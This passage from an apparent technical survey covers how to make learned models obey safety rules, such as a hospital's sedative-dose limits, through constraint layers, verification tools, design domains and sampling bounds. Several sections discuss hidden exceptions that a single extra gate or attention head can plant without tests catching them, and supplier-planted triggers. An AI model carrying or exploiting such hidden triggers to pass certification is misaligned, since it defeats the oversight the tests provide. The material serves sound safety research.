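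$$z_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{refuse}} + \sum_{j \in A}\hat{y}_j + |A|\,\varepsilon}{1 + |A|}$$

and gives each option in *A* that value minus *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, "refuse" gets 0.505 and "approve" 0.495, so the decision changes and the probabilities move no further than they must.

CASPER's rules concern only outputs. For Rules A and B, the hospital would have to test the input condition separately and give the layer the options the rule permits. The test takes one comparison for Rule A and three for Rule B. With a single yes/no output, the layer also gives the same final decision as a hand-written check.

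The layer becomes useful when a model has several outputs that restrict one another. Suppose the model also chooses an infusion rate, a bed and whether to attach a monitor. A high rate requires a monitor, and ward beds have none. Before the model runs, CASPER works backwards through the outputs and derives that a high rate and a ward bed cannot be combined. The layer therefore never picks both, which would leave no permitted choice for the monitor.

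For *r* rules and *n* outputs with up to *k* options each, this preparation takes time proportional to

$$(r + n)\,k^{\,w+1}$$

where *w*, the conflict width, is the largest number of earlier outputs that can jointly restrict a later one. With 50 rules, 100 outputs and four options, a width of 3 gives about 38,000 steps and a width of 10 about 630 million. No design can avoid such growth for every set of rules. As Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, some of these logical problems are NP-hard, so a network of manageable size cannot solve all of them unless P equals NP.

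Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on maps from a computer game, where a network had to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 30 × 30 grid. A valid path is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the goal.

| Version | Valid paths | Cheapest path found |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer during training, removed afterwards | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Layer added only after training | 100% | 11.5% |
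| Layer throughout | 100% | 12.1% |

With the layer in place, every path was valid, but nearly nine in ten were not the lowest-cost path. Training with the layer taught the network very little about what makes a path valid, so the network can't be relied on to follow the rule if the layer is removed.

If a recorded decision contradicts the rule by approving the 12 mg order, such a layer keeps the projected probability of "approve" at 0.495 however strongly the network favours approval, so the record has no further influence on the weights. Konathala and colleagues describe this loss of gradient in general terms and add a term to the training loss that pulls the network's own output towards the projected one.

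A layer that enforces rules can reduce accuracy even when no label breaks a rule. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated tasks whose data always obeyed the rules. CCN+, an older layer, raised accuracy by about one percentage point on moderately restrictive rules, but lowered it by 1.3 points when the network had 16,000 training records. Leaving the network unchanged and using a solver to replace each forbidden output with the nearest permitted one raised accuracy in every reported setting. The largest gains came from a model that predicts the outputs one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict each new one. It never saw the rules and almost never broke them, but it does not guarantee that its outputs obey them.

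Researchers can also write a rule straight into a network's weights. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received 30 new specifications in plain language and for each one wrote a short program that set every weight of a network without training data. The researchers proved that 25 of the 30 networks are exact. An earlier network in their collection checks the Luhn checksum on 16-digit card numbers and is right on all 10¹⁶ of them. Such checksums resemble parity, and the researchers prove that the gradient carries exponentially little information about which one a network should learn. Writing the weights directly avoids this problem, but they add that for a rule standing alone, the ordinary program is simpler than the network.

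### Searching for counterexamples

The hospital can also look for the model's mistakes and train on them, without changing the network's design. It uses a solver to search for an order that meets Rule B's condition but that the model approves. The solver might return a dose of 6.2 mg for a patient with low kidney function and a second sedative running. The hospital adds this order to the training data with the label "refuse", retrains, and repeats until the solver finds no more such orders. The search produces rare cases that past records lack, focusing on those the model gets wrong. However, retraining can correct the model's answer on one order and break it on another, so for a neural network the loop is not guaranteed to end.

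Goyal and colleagues remove this uncertainty by using the solver during training. At each step, their method finds which way to change the weights to lower the error. The solver then searches roughly in that direction for nearby weights that obey the rule on every input within stated ranges and fit as many records as possible from a small batch. If it finds none within five seconds, the method steps back and tries again.

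The amount of checking depends less on the features in a rule's condition than on those the condition leaves free. A linear score is highest at an extreme value of each feature. If doses range from 0 to 20 mg, confirming Rule A therefore means checking the two extreme doses (10 and 20) with all 16 combinations of the other four features, or 32 orders. Rule B fixes two of those features, so it needs only eight. Each further yes/no feature that a rule does not mention doubles the count. For a linear score, a solver can avoid checking every order by taking the worst value of each feature separately. This shortcut is not generally available for neural networks, and Goyal and colleagues could not make their method work for them.

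For their linear models, training took roughly 2, 6 and 30 times as long on the three tasks as with a penalty. Accuracy was 78.0% against 78.4% on the loans and 80.8% against 82.9% on the songs, differences that they do not consider significant. They measured accuracy only on test records that obey the rule, so these figures exclude any accuracy lost by enforcing the rule on records that break it.

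Every recorded approval above 10 mg conflicts with the counterexamples that the hospital adds for retraining. A flexible network may fit both by approving a tiny region around each of those records, and the next search will find these regions. The hospital would have to relabel or remove the records before retraining.

### Overriding the model

The remaining method leaves the model as it is and corrects its output. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two open-source prototypes of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. A planning calculation produces a table of the right advice for every point on a grid of situations, but the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and current flight computers have about 512 MB. The researchers trained small networks to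 reproduce the table, ran them on every grid point, and stored the right advice for the points the networks got wrong in a much smaller table. The system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
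| Total size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Total size of the error tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system is right at every grid point, however good the networks are, though worse networks need a larger table. But the grid for climbing has one more input and is 75 times as large, and the real system for drones would have about 1.2 billion points per network. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. A reading between two points gets the advice for the nearest one, which may not suit it.

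The hospital can write Rules A and B as two lines of code instead of using a table. The code needs one comparison per condition, whereas a table has to cover every combination of feature values. Goyal and colleagues did the equivalent with their loan and song data, replacing each forbidden prediction with the best permitted one. No violations remained, and accuracy was as good as with any other method. The approach failed on household spending, because when the predicted total exceeds income, the rule doesn't determine which item to cut. Rules A and B don't have this problem, because the only correction is to refuse.

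An override works only if the hospital can measure the rule's features reliably when the order arrives. If a clerk types 1.2 instead of 12, the check for Rule A lets the order through. If the kidney result is missing and the software records it as normal, the check for Rule B does not fire. Such errors become more likely as a rule has more conditions. Suppose the system detects each of Rule B's conditions 98% of the time when it holds, and the errors are independent. The check then misses 6% of the cases where it should fire, compared with 2% for a rule with one such condition. A missing reading should therefore lead to a refusal or a call to a pharmacist, although this will cause some needless refusals.

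A check on a condition such as "a vehicle in the same lane" needs another learned model to detect the condition, and can be no more reliable than that model. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the same dependence for Sudoku puzzles. SATNet, a network that learns the rules from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it trained on, which had 31 to 42 digits given, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 given. NeurASP uses a network only to read the digits and a solver to apply the rules. Its answers always obey the rules for the digits as read, and its remaining errors come from misread digits.

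### Does obeying some rules carry over to others?

These methods handle only the rules that someone has written down, and the hospital surely cares about more than those. It would help if a model that had learned many rules also obeyed similar rules it had not been taught. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) present a theory of this kind of generalization, Aligned-PAC learning, in *Alignment via Generalization*. It extends the "probably approximately correct" framework from individual records to whole rules.

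In their theory, a rule consists of a loss *ℓ*, a distribution *D* of inputs on which to measure it, and the largest average loss *τ* that is acceptable. For Rule B, *ℓ* would be 1 when the model approves and 0 when it refuses, *D* would produce only orders that meet the condition, and *τ* might be 1%. The average loss is then the violation rate. Rules themselves come from a further distribution *T*, and the aim is to find a model *h* that minimises

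$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

which is the chance that a randomly drawn rule is one the model breaks too often. Each rule has its own inputs, so Rule B counts as much as a rule that applies to every order. Doing better than *τ* on one rule earns nothing, so it can't make up for failing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing it takes to check a finished model. The tester draws 120 rules at random, tries 35 inputs on each, and accepts the model only if it stays within the tolerance on all 120. A model that exceeds the tolerance by more than 10 percentage points on over 5% of all rules then has at most a 5% chance of passing. Detecting excesses of one percentage point instead of ten takes 3,466 inputs per rule. The test can also reject acceptable models. A model that breaks every rule at exactly the tolerated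 rate of 1% will show a violation on about 30% of the rules tested, and will almost certainly fail.

It takes many more rules to estimate how much worse a model does on rules in general than on its training rules. When violations are measured by the square of the excess over *τ*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method needs 3,506 new rules to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A second method needs fewer inputs, but they prove that the number of rules must grow with the inverse square of the desired accuracy. Few hospitals could write that many independent rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent generate them, but warn that the agent may have the same blind spots as the model.

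They also give a training method that starts with equal weight on every rule. Each round trains a model on the weighted rules, tests it on fresh inputs and raises the weight of the rules it broke. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each case. With 100 rules and an advantage of 0.1 over the tolerances in each round, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, though fewer may be enough in practice. It assumes that a single model could satisfy every rule by some margin, and that ordinary training reliably finds a good model for any weighting. Both assumptions would fail if two of the hospital's rules clashed.

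Even then, the guarantee covers only the training rules. Nobody has proved how many rules a model must be trained on before it also satisfies rules it has never seen, except in simple cases, such as a finite list of candidate models whose loss on each rule is known exactly. Every result also depends on *T*. If the hospital trains and tests a model only on threshold rules, it can't tell from a passing result whether the model satisfies Rule C.

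Experiments on language models suggest that how well trained behaviour carries over to new situations depends heavily on the training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. In Aligned-PAC terms, the model did well on the rules it had trained on but no better on the wider population. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, which looked much less like the test, cut its own misbehaviour on a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why.

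## How does a rule's difficulty limit where a model can safely be used?

The hospital will rarely be able to show that its model obeys a rule on every possible order. It may still be able to show that the model obeys the rule on orders for adults with a recorded kidney result and a dose of at most 20 mg per hour, and then use the model only for those orders. The safe operating region is the set of inputs on which there is adequate evidence that the model obeys its rules, so more testing can enlarge it even if the model stays the same. A difficult rule tends to shrink the region, either because the model gets more inputs wrong or because it takes more evidence to rule out mistakes.

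### Conditions of use in driving and aviation

Engineers who build automated vehicles and aircraft already specify the conditions under which a system should work, called its operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, trace the term to the car industry, where it covers conditions such as place, weather and time of day for an automated driving system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition for any system based on AI.

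A system's design domain is where its makers intend it to work, and its safe operating region is where the evidence supports using it. Deployers want the safe operating region to cover the whole design domain, but it often doesn't. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn the sign. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A list of permitted conditions would not reveal either of the gaps inside the domain.

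Design domains, like rules, cover both single features and combinations of them. They list the range of each parameter, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and describe how the parameters limit one another. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen and colleagues note that many ranges are easy to state in advance, but the relationships can be almost impossible to state in advance. If the hospital set only ranges, with doses up to 20 mg and body weights from 40 to 150 kg, its domain would include 20 mg for a 40 kg patient, a combination that may not appear in its records.

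They therefore derive the domain from data. Each past record becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function α*ᵢ* that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. A new input *x* gets the combined score

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}(1 - \alpha_i(x))$$

and belongs to the domain if the score reaches a threshold. If two nearby records contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Records known to lie outside the domain narrow the nearby bells until the score there is low enough. The result can follow a curved relationship between features, where a box would include combinations that never occur.

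Such a domain shows where conditions have occurred, which is weaker than showing where the model obeys its rules. The method merges near-duplicate records, and the number of times a condition occurred does not affect the domain's shape. A single order meeting Rule B's condition could therefore add a small, isolated region of similar orders to the domain, even though one order is almost no evidence about the violation rate.

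### How small errors shrink the region

Suppose a rule depends on *k* independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with a true cut-off at 0.5. The model has learned the right kind of rule, but each of its cut-offs may be wrong by up to 0.05. Each feature then has a 10% chance of falling between 0.45 and 0.55, where the model might put it on the wrong side of the cut-off.

For parity, one misplaced feature reverses the answer. The answer is certain only if all *k* features avoid their doubtful bands, so the doubtful share of inputs is

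$$1 - 0.9^k$$

A conjunction behaves differently. If one feature is clearly below its cut-off, the condition fails, and errors in the other features don't matter. The condition certainly holds when every feature is above 0.55 and might hold when every feature is above 0.45, so the doubtful share is

$$0.55^k - 0.45^k$$

| Number of features | 1 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: doubtful share of all inputs | 10% | 34% | 65% |
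| Conjunction: share of inputs that meet the condition | 50% | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| Conjunction: doubtful share of all inputs | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Conjunction: doubtful volume ÷ volume the rule protects | 0.2 | 0.81 | 2.2 |

With parity, small errors in each feature add up and make many inputs unusable. To keep the share of doubtful inputs at 10% with ten features, the hospital would have to locate each cut-off to within about 0.005, ten times more precisely.

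With a conjunction, the doubtful share shrinks as features are added, and a model with ten slightly wrong cut-offs is right on at least 99.8% of inputs. This overall accuracy can hide frequent failures on the cases the rule is meant to catch, because they make up only 0.1% of inputs, less than half the size of the doubtful zone. If every learned cut-off is 0.05 too high, the model misses 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of them. If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value within the limits, it misses about 22% on average.

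If the rule is a conjunction, the hospital can lower each learned cut-off by 0.05 so that the model never misses a protected case. With ten features, the model then wrongly refuses at most 0.5% of all inputs. This doesn't work for parity, because moving a cut-off only moves the mistakes. The hospital would instead have to send every doubtful order to a pharmacist, which with ten features is about two orders in three.

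These figures depend on the example's assumptions. Real features often bunch together far from a cut-off, which makes the doubtful bands matter less. Rule C has no bands, because a unit setting is either milligrams or micrograms. But an error limit of 0.05 is optimistic for long conjunctions, since only about ten of 10,000 records would meet a ten-part condition and help to locate its cut-offs. The example also assumes that the model has learned the right kind of rule. If it has learned a simpler pattern, it can also be wrong on inputs far from any cut-off.

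### Proving a rule over a region

How hard a rule is to verify formally depends partly on the shape of its condition. A conjunction of cut-offs, such as "dose from 4 to 20, low kidney function, second sedative running", is a single box that a verification tool can take directly as input. A parity of ten features splits into 512 separate boxes, and the tool must check them all.

The difficulty also depends on the network. A standard neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which neurons are "on" (passing on a positive number), the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that verification is NP-complete, according to *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One set of competition tasks described by Ladner and colleagues illustrates why. Each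 task turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose output reaches 1 on some yes/no input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a tool that completes the task also determines whether the formula has a solution.

Tools avoid trying every on/off pattern by working with bounds. Suppose a neuron's input *h* lies between −1 and 3. Its output is then at most 0.75*h* + 0.75, a straight line that meets the true output at both ends. Replacing every undecided neuron with such lines lets the tool quickly compute a limit on the network's output. If that limit is too loose to prove the rule, the tool splits the region, or splits a neuron into its on and off cases, and computes tighter limits for each part. Splitting the example neuron at *h* = 0 removes the error from its line.

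Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, whose main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. The table shows the top four and a simple baseline.

| Tool | Rules proved | Counterexamples found | Settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
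| SuperSimple (baseline) | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

Vibecheck is new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

The 94% figure is not a hospital's own chance of getting an answer, because the people who proposed the tasks often removed easy ones, and many tasks concern tiny changes to one image. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but in some questions about it only a single pixel can vary. The closest match to the hospital's model is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. When researchers first checked its ten rules, some checks took days and others never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds per question.

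More flexible networks can be much harder to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the best tool ran out of time on 6.6% of questions about one group of image classifiers and 14.3% for a wider version. The wider version was slightly more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%). This matters for complicated rules, which may need a more flexible network to represent them.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. NeuralSAT made 94 errors and several other entrants also made errors, which is a reason to check an important rule with two independent tools. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

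### Mapping where the model obeys

Verification checks whether a model satisfies a rule throughout a region of inputs chosen in advance. If it doesn't, the hospital still needs to know in which part of the region it can use the model. Preimage methods find that part by working backwards from the permitted outputs to the inputs that produce them.

Computing an exact map of which inputs give permitted outputs is infeasible for large networks, so PREMAP computes an inner and an outer approximation, each a collection of non-overlapping shapes with flat sides. Every input in the inner approximation gives a permitted output, and every input outside the outer one gives a forbidden output. Suppose PREMAP calculates that, for doses between 10 and 20 mg, the model's margin in favour of refusal is at least 0.5 × dose − 5.5. The margin is positive above 11 mg, so PREMAP adds those doses to the inner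 approximation. It then splits the remaining range, 10 to 11 mg, and looks for better bounds there. The process can stop at any time with a valid, if incomplete, map.

The two approximations also bound the share of a region's volume where the model breaks the rule. If the inner one covers 93% of the region and the outer one 97%, the model breaks the rule in between 3% and 7% of it. Zhang and colleagues use this to check statements such as "the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of this region". The share of orders affected could be much larger, because a strip that makes up 3% of the volume might contain most of the hospital's orders if pharmacists tend to prescribe round numbers.

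Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that finding exactly which inputs give a permitted output is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula. Their method, RF-ProVe, gives statistical confidence instead of an exact answer. It samples inputs, records the network's outputs and trains many randomised decision trees on them. Each branch of a tree ends in a box of inputs, and the method keeps the boxes where every sample had a permitted output. Those samples may have passed by luck, so RF-ProVe then tests enough new inputs from each box to reach the required confidence, and discards the box if any of them fails.

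### How many tests are enough?

To decide how many inputs to draw, RF-ProVe uses the first section's formula for a test with zero failures, solved for the number of tests. If a share *p* of a box breaks the rule, the chance that every test passes is no more than δ when the number of tests is at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Ruling out a violation rate of *p* = 1%, with a δ = 5% risk of wrongly passing the model, takes 299 tests with no failures. If *p* and δ are both 0.1%, it takes 6,905. Allowing one failure in the first case raises the number from 299 to 473.

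This calculation is for a single box. If a forest proposes 1,000 boxes, each with slightly more than 1% of its volume bad, dozens of them could pass 299 tests by chance. To keep the risk at 5% across all 1,000, the tester needs a δ of 0.005% for each box, which raises the number of tests per box to 986. The increase is only about threefold because *n* grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The same formula applies to orders from the hospital's wards, but an order counts as a test only if it meets the rule's condition. For a threshold rule that applies to 10% of orders, it takes about 3,000 ordinary orders to get 299 qualifying tests. For Rule B, which applies to one order in a thousand, it takes about 300,000, and adding a condition that only one in ten of those qualifying orders meets raises that to three million. The hospital can avoid the wait by constructing orders that meet the condition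 and using the rule to determine the right answers. The resulting limit applies to the constructed orders, which may differ from real ones in ways that matter.

Constructing inputs is easy for a table of five features but difficult for images. To construct images, Mozumder and colleagues label each training picture with terms such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane", then select the pictures that meet a rule's condition. They use these to adjust a pretrained image generator separately for each rule. An unadjusted generator, given only the condition in words, produced scenes with cars driving the wrong way and the camera at varying heights.

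The researchers' rules for faces and digits used combinations found in fewer than 1% of the pictures. Across 19 rules on three datasets, 91.9% of the generated pictures met the intended condition, according to automatic classifiers. The tests revealed violations of 17 of the 19 rules. People inspected samples of the failing pictures from the ten cases with the most failures, and the researchers estimated that at most 11.5% of all tests were false alarms, where the picture did not meet the rule's condition.

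The results for two of the driving rules depended heavily on the generated pictures. The network often broke the rule to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failures the researchers examined, the light was far away. They suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the rule. Another rule required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failures they sampled contained a vehicle that was too close, so the failures came from the generator. After they removed training pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, the estimated false alarms fell from 11.3% to 0.1% of tests.

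The method still needs some real examples of each combination. Without any in the training pictures, the generator cannot be adjusted, and its output may no longer resemble what the camera would see.

### What examples alone cannot certify

A model that passes its tests may still break the rule on an untested input. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) calculate how many examples it takes to rule this out, assuming the tester knows which family of functions the model belongs to. They look for the smallest set of labelled examples that only the intended function in that family fits.

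The proof starts with *t* yes/no features, which have 2ᵗ combinations of values. For each combination, it constructs a function that differs from the intended one only on some inputs with that combination. Each example can rule out only the function built for its combination, so the tester needs at least 2ᵗ examples, or about a million for 20 features and a trillion for 40.

Fitting an impostor into a model takes very little extra capacity. In a circuit of threshold gates (units that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off) with at least two layers, one additional gate is enough. It detects the chosen combination and feeds the final gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. The hidden exception is therefore a conjunction, the kind of rule that is easiest to overlook in ordinary data. For the idealised transformers in the paper, one additional attention head (a component that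 combines information from different positions) and six more numbers per position are enough. In both cases, a modest number of examples can certify some functions in the smaller family, but certifying the same functions after the small addition takes exponentially many.

Allowing a fixed share of mistakes greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If the model may be wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the impostor argument requires only 256 examples, and a number that grows polynomially with the input size is always enough. But for a model with 40 features, 0.1% of inputs is still about a billion, which could include every input to which a rare rule applies.

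Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for impostors that arise naturally. They trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, then tested the models that made no mistakes on two sets of checks. With 10-bit numbers, ten models still made errors on new inputs. No two failed on the same input, so exposing them all would have taken ten well-chosen examples. Random testing would have needed 3,010,601 inputs, nearly the entire test set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all.

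These models were nevertheless very accurate, with a median of five errors in about 3.1 million test inputs. Many hospitals would accept that rate. We don't yet know whether training tends to produce much worse impostors, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that training's biases may make certification easier than the worst case. The lower bound also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the weights. It also has little effect on models with few features. The hospital's four yes/no features have only 16 combinations, and a tester can cover each of them at many doses.

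### Does worst-case hardness apply to real rules?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses arguments of this kind to reach a much broader conclusion, that machine learning can never make a highly capable AI system safe. Yao starts from the "enumeration paradox": people use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but teaching a model to be safe requires examples that cover every rule. Yao assumes that the systems can represent arbitrary functions on many inputs, that safety means no catastrophic output on any input, that more error never means less risk, and that society's tolerance for error approaches zero as systems become more powerful.

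The safe settings of a model's weights can have volume among all possible settings. One of Yao's theorems states that for a network they have none (measure zero), so training will almost surely miss them. Yao argues that some tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but this is false for a rule like Rule A. If a model approves every dose below a learned cut-off, any cut-off from 0 to 10 mg obeys the rule, so moving it from 9 to 9.01 does no harm. Even if Yao were right about tiny changes, measure zero would not follow, because a set can contain no solid region and still have volume. For example, the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no complete interval, but their total length is 1. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear models (0.372%) were safe, with a hazard probability below the 1% limit.

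The theorem's conclusion holds for rules that demand exact equality, such as "the predicted parts must add up to the predicted total". Training is unlikely to satisfy such a rule exactly, but designers can enforce this one by computing the total from the parts.

Another theorem shows that proving an unrestricted model perfectly safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of the NP-completeness result above. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so some models and rules can still be easy to check. The hospital's linear score needed eight checks for Rule B, and the contest tools settle most of their questions within minutes.

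Yao extends this theorem to small error rates, and argues that a target such as one failure in a billion is also out of reach. The extension applies only when the target is below the model's smallest possible nonzero error rate. If all inputs are equally likely, that rate is one divided by the number of inputs. The extension therefore covers a one-in-a-billion target only for models with fewer than a billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For models with more possible inputs, the zero-failures formula gives about three billion tests, which take 35 days at Yao's example rate of 1,000 decisions a second. The hard part is drawing those tests from the situations the system will meet.

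Yao's argument about rare disasters is stronger. To learn from experience about an event with probability *p*, a system needs more than 1/*p* observations, and nobody can collect millions of real catastrophes. This problem affects hazards that nobody has thought of, and no method in this section provides evidence about those. Rule B avoids it because the hospital knows the rule and can construct the dangerous orders.

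Yao also claims, with plausible reasons and short sketches, that safety rules contain too much information to fit in a network and that training for ability generally undoes safety. But the rules need not fit in the weights, since a hospital can keep its drug limits in a database. The prostate-cancer models in the first section are a counterexample to a general conflict between ability and safety, since building in the clinicians' expectations did not lower the measured accuracy.

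Yao defends the worst-case assumption on the grounds that a capable system is an optimiser, which seeks out the edge cases that a random test would miss. The assumption is reasonable for an AI agent that chooses its own actions, a model whose users try to get round its rules, or a model from a supplier who might have planted a hidden trigger. But hospital orders are not chosen to defeat the model, so an average over realistic orders is useful to the hospital, provided the hospital measures it separately for each rule.

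### What should happen outside the region?

When an input falls outside the safe operating region, the system should stop relying on the model. Hodge and colleagues describe how it can immediately alert a human operator or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. Repeated alerts may mean the world has changed, and developers may then need to retrain the model and revise the design domain and the safety argument.

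Sometimes a system can hand over control before it leaves the region. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, did this for a small self-driving racing car. They trained a network to mark out a set of states (position, heading and so on) and formally verified that a simple backup controller, starting anywhere in the set, keeps the car in it and within the safety limits. At each step, the system predicts whether the main controller's next action would keep the car in the set. If not, the backup takes over.

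The size of the verified set determines how often the backup interferes. During training, the researchers used RF-ProVe to map where the marked-out set was still wrong, and generally got larger verified sets in less time. The car broke no safety limits in a simulator or on a real track that it had not seen before. The guarantee assumes that the learned model of the car's motion is exact within the set, and the track test provides evidence about that assumption.

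This works because the car's next state depends on its current state and action. But orders reach the hospital independently of one another, so the system has to recognise an unsuitable order when it arrives. Out-of-distribution detectors do this by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. Hodge and colleagues cite a detector that was over 90% accurate at identifying images slightly unlike its training data, given only the names of the unfamiliar categories.

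Even that may not be enough when unsuitable inputs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 orders lie outside the region, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Only nine of its 1,008 alarms are genuine, so the pharmacists may soon stop taking them seriously.

Detectors also have particular trouble with unusual combinations of common values. A check on each feature separately would pass most orders that meet Rule B's condition, because a dose of 6 mg, low kidney function and a second sedative are each common enough. A detector that considers the features together may flag the combination as unusual. No measure of novelty can reveal cases where the data are plentiful but the model learned the wrong thing, because those inputs resemble the training data. Only evidence about the model's answers, such as a proof, a preimage map or a targeted test, can locate them.

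A learned detector also needs its own evidence that it works. Christensen and colleagues leave such detectors out of their method because each would need its own design domain. Where the boundary of the region is explicit, a few lines of ordinary code are more dependable. In the example with cut-offs at 0.5, the code only has to check whether any feature lies between 0.45 and 0.55. It would flag every doubtful order, as long as the recorded values were correct, but for a ten-feature parity rule it would send about two-thirds of all orders to a pharmacist.

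## When a model breaks a rule, does the rule conflict with the data, or are the data noisy?

If the hospital's model approves a dose above 10 mg per hour, the remedy depends on whether it learned to do so from past orders. To find out, it helps to measure the data contradiction rate in the training records and the violation rate in the model's outputs. Neither requires new labels, because the rule alone determines which answers break it.

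### The Rule Violation Score

Delplanque and colleagues combine the two numbers in what they call the Rule Violation Score. For a rule *r*, they compute a contradiction rate *d*ᵣ in the data and a rate *p*ᵣ in the model's predictions, each as

$$\frac{\text{contradictions}}{\text{contradictions} + \text{confirmations}}$$

The count excludes cases that the data don't settle. In the family data, if a rule implies that X is Y's father, a missing fact doesn't contradict it, but a record listing X as Y's mother does. The hospital's orders all have labels, so the count includes every order that a rule covers.

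A rule counts as hard if the data never contradict it, and the model's score is then the number of contradictions among its predictions. Otherwise the rule is soft and the score is *p*ᵣ/*d*ᵣ, so a score of 1 means the model contradicts the rule as often as the data do. Users can also declare a rule hard even if the data contradict it.

Higher accuracy need not come with more rule violations. On the family data, CompGCN ranked right answers higher than UniKER but contradicted the hard rules far more often. AnyBURL, which predicts by applying rules it has extracted from the data, was the best model on both measures. Its ranking score was 0.973, where 1 means that the right answer always came first, compared with 0.912 for CompGCN. It averaged 5.89 contradictions per hard rule, compared with 426 for CompGCN.

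The soft score divides the rate at which a model breaks a rule by the rate at which the data contradict it. The data contradict the deliberately faulty father/son rule in 46.7% of cases, so even a model that always broke this rule would score only 1/0.467, or about 2.1. CompGCN's average soft score was 38.1, so most of that must come from soft rules that the data hardly ever contradict. A high score can therefore go with a low violation rate. A model that breaks a rule on 1% of orders scores 10 if 0.1% of the records contradict the rule, while a model that breaks a rule on 30% of orders scores 1.2 if 25% of the records do.

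The default split between hard and soft rules also depends on how many records a rule covers. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a correct rule that covers ten records has a 60% chance of showing no contradictions and counting as hard, while one that covers 400 has almost no chance. Reading the two rates together with the number of records is safer than relying on the split.

| Records contradict the rule | Model breaks the rule | Likely explanation |
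|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | The model has learned the rule, or the rule hardly ever applies |
| Rarely | Often | Under-training: the model is too simple, or training missed the rule |
| Often | Rarely | Random label noise that the model has averaged out, or real exceptions that it has failed to learn |
| Often | Often | Conflict, or label noise concentrated in some kinds of case |

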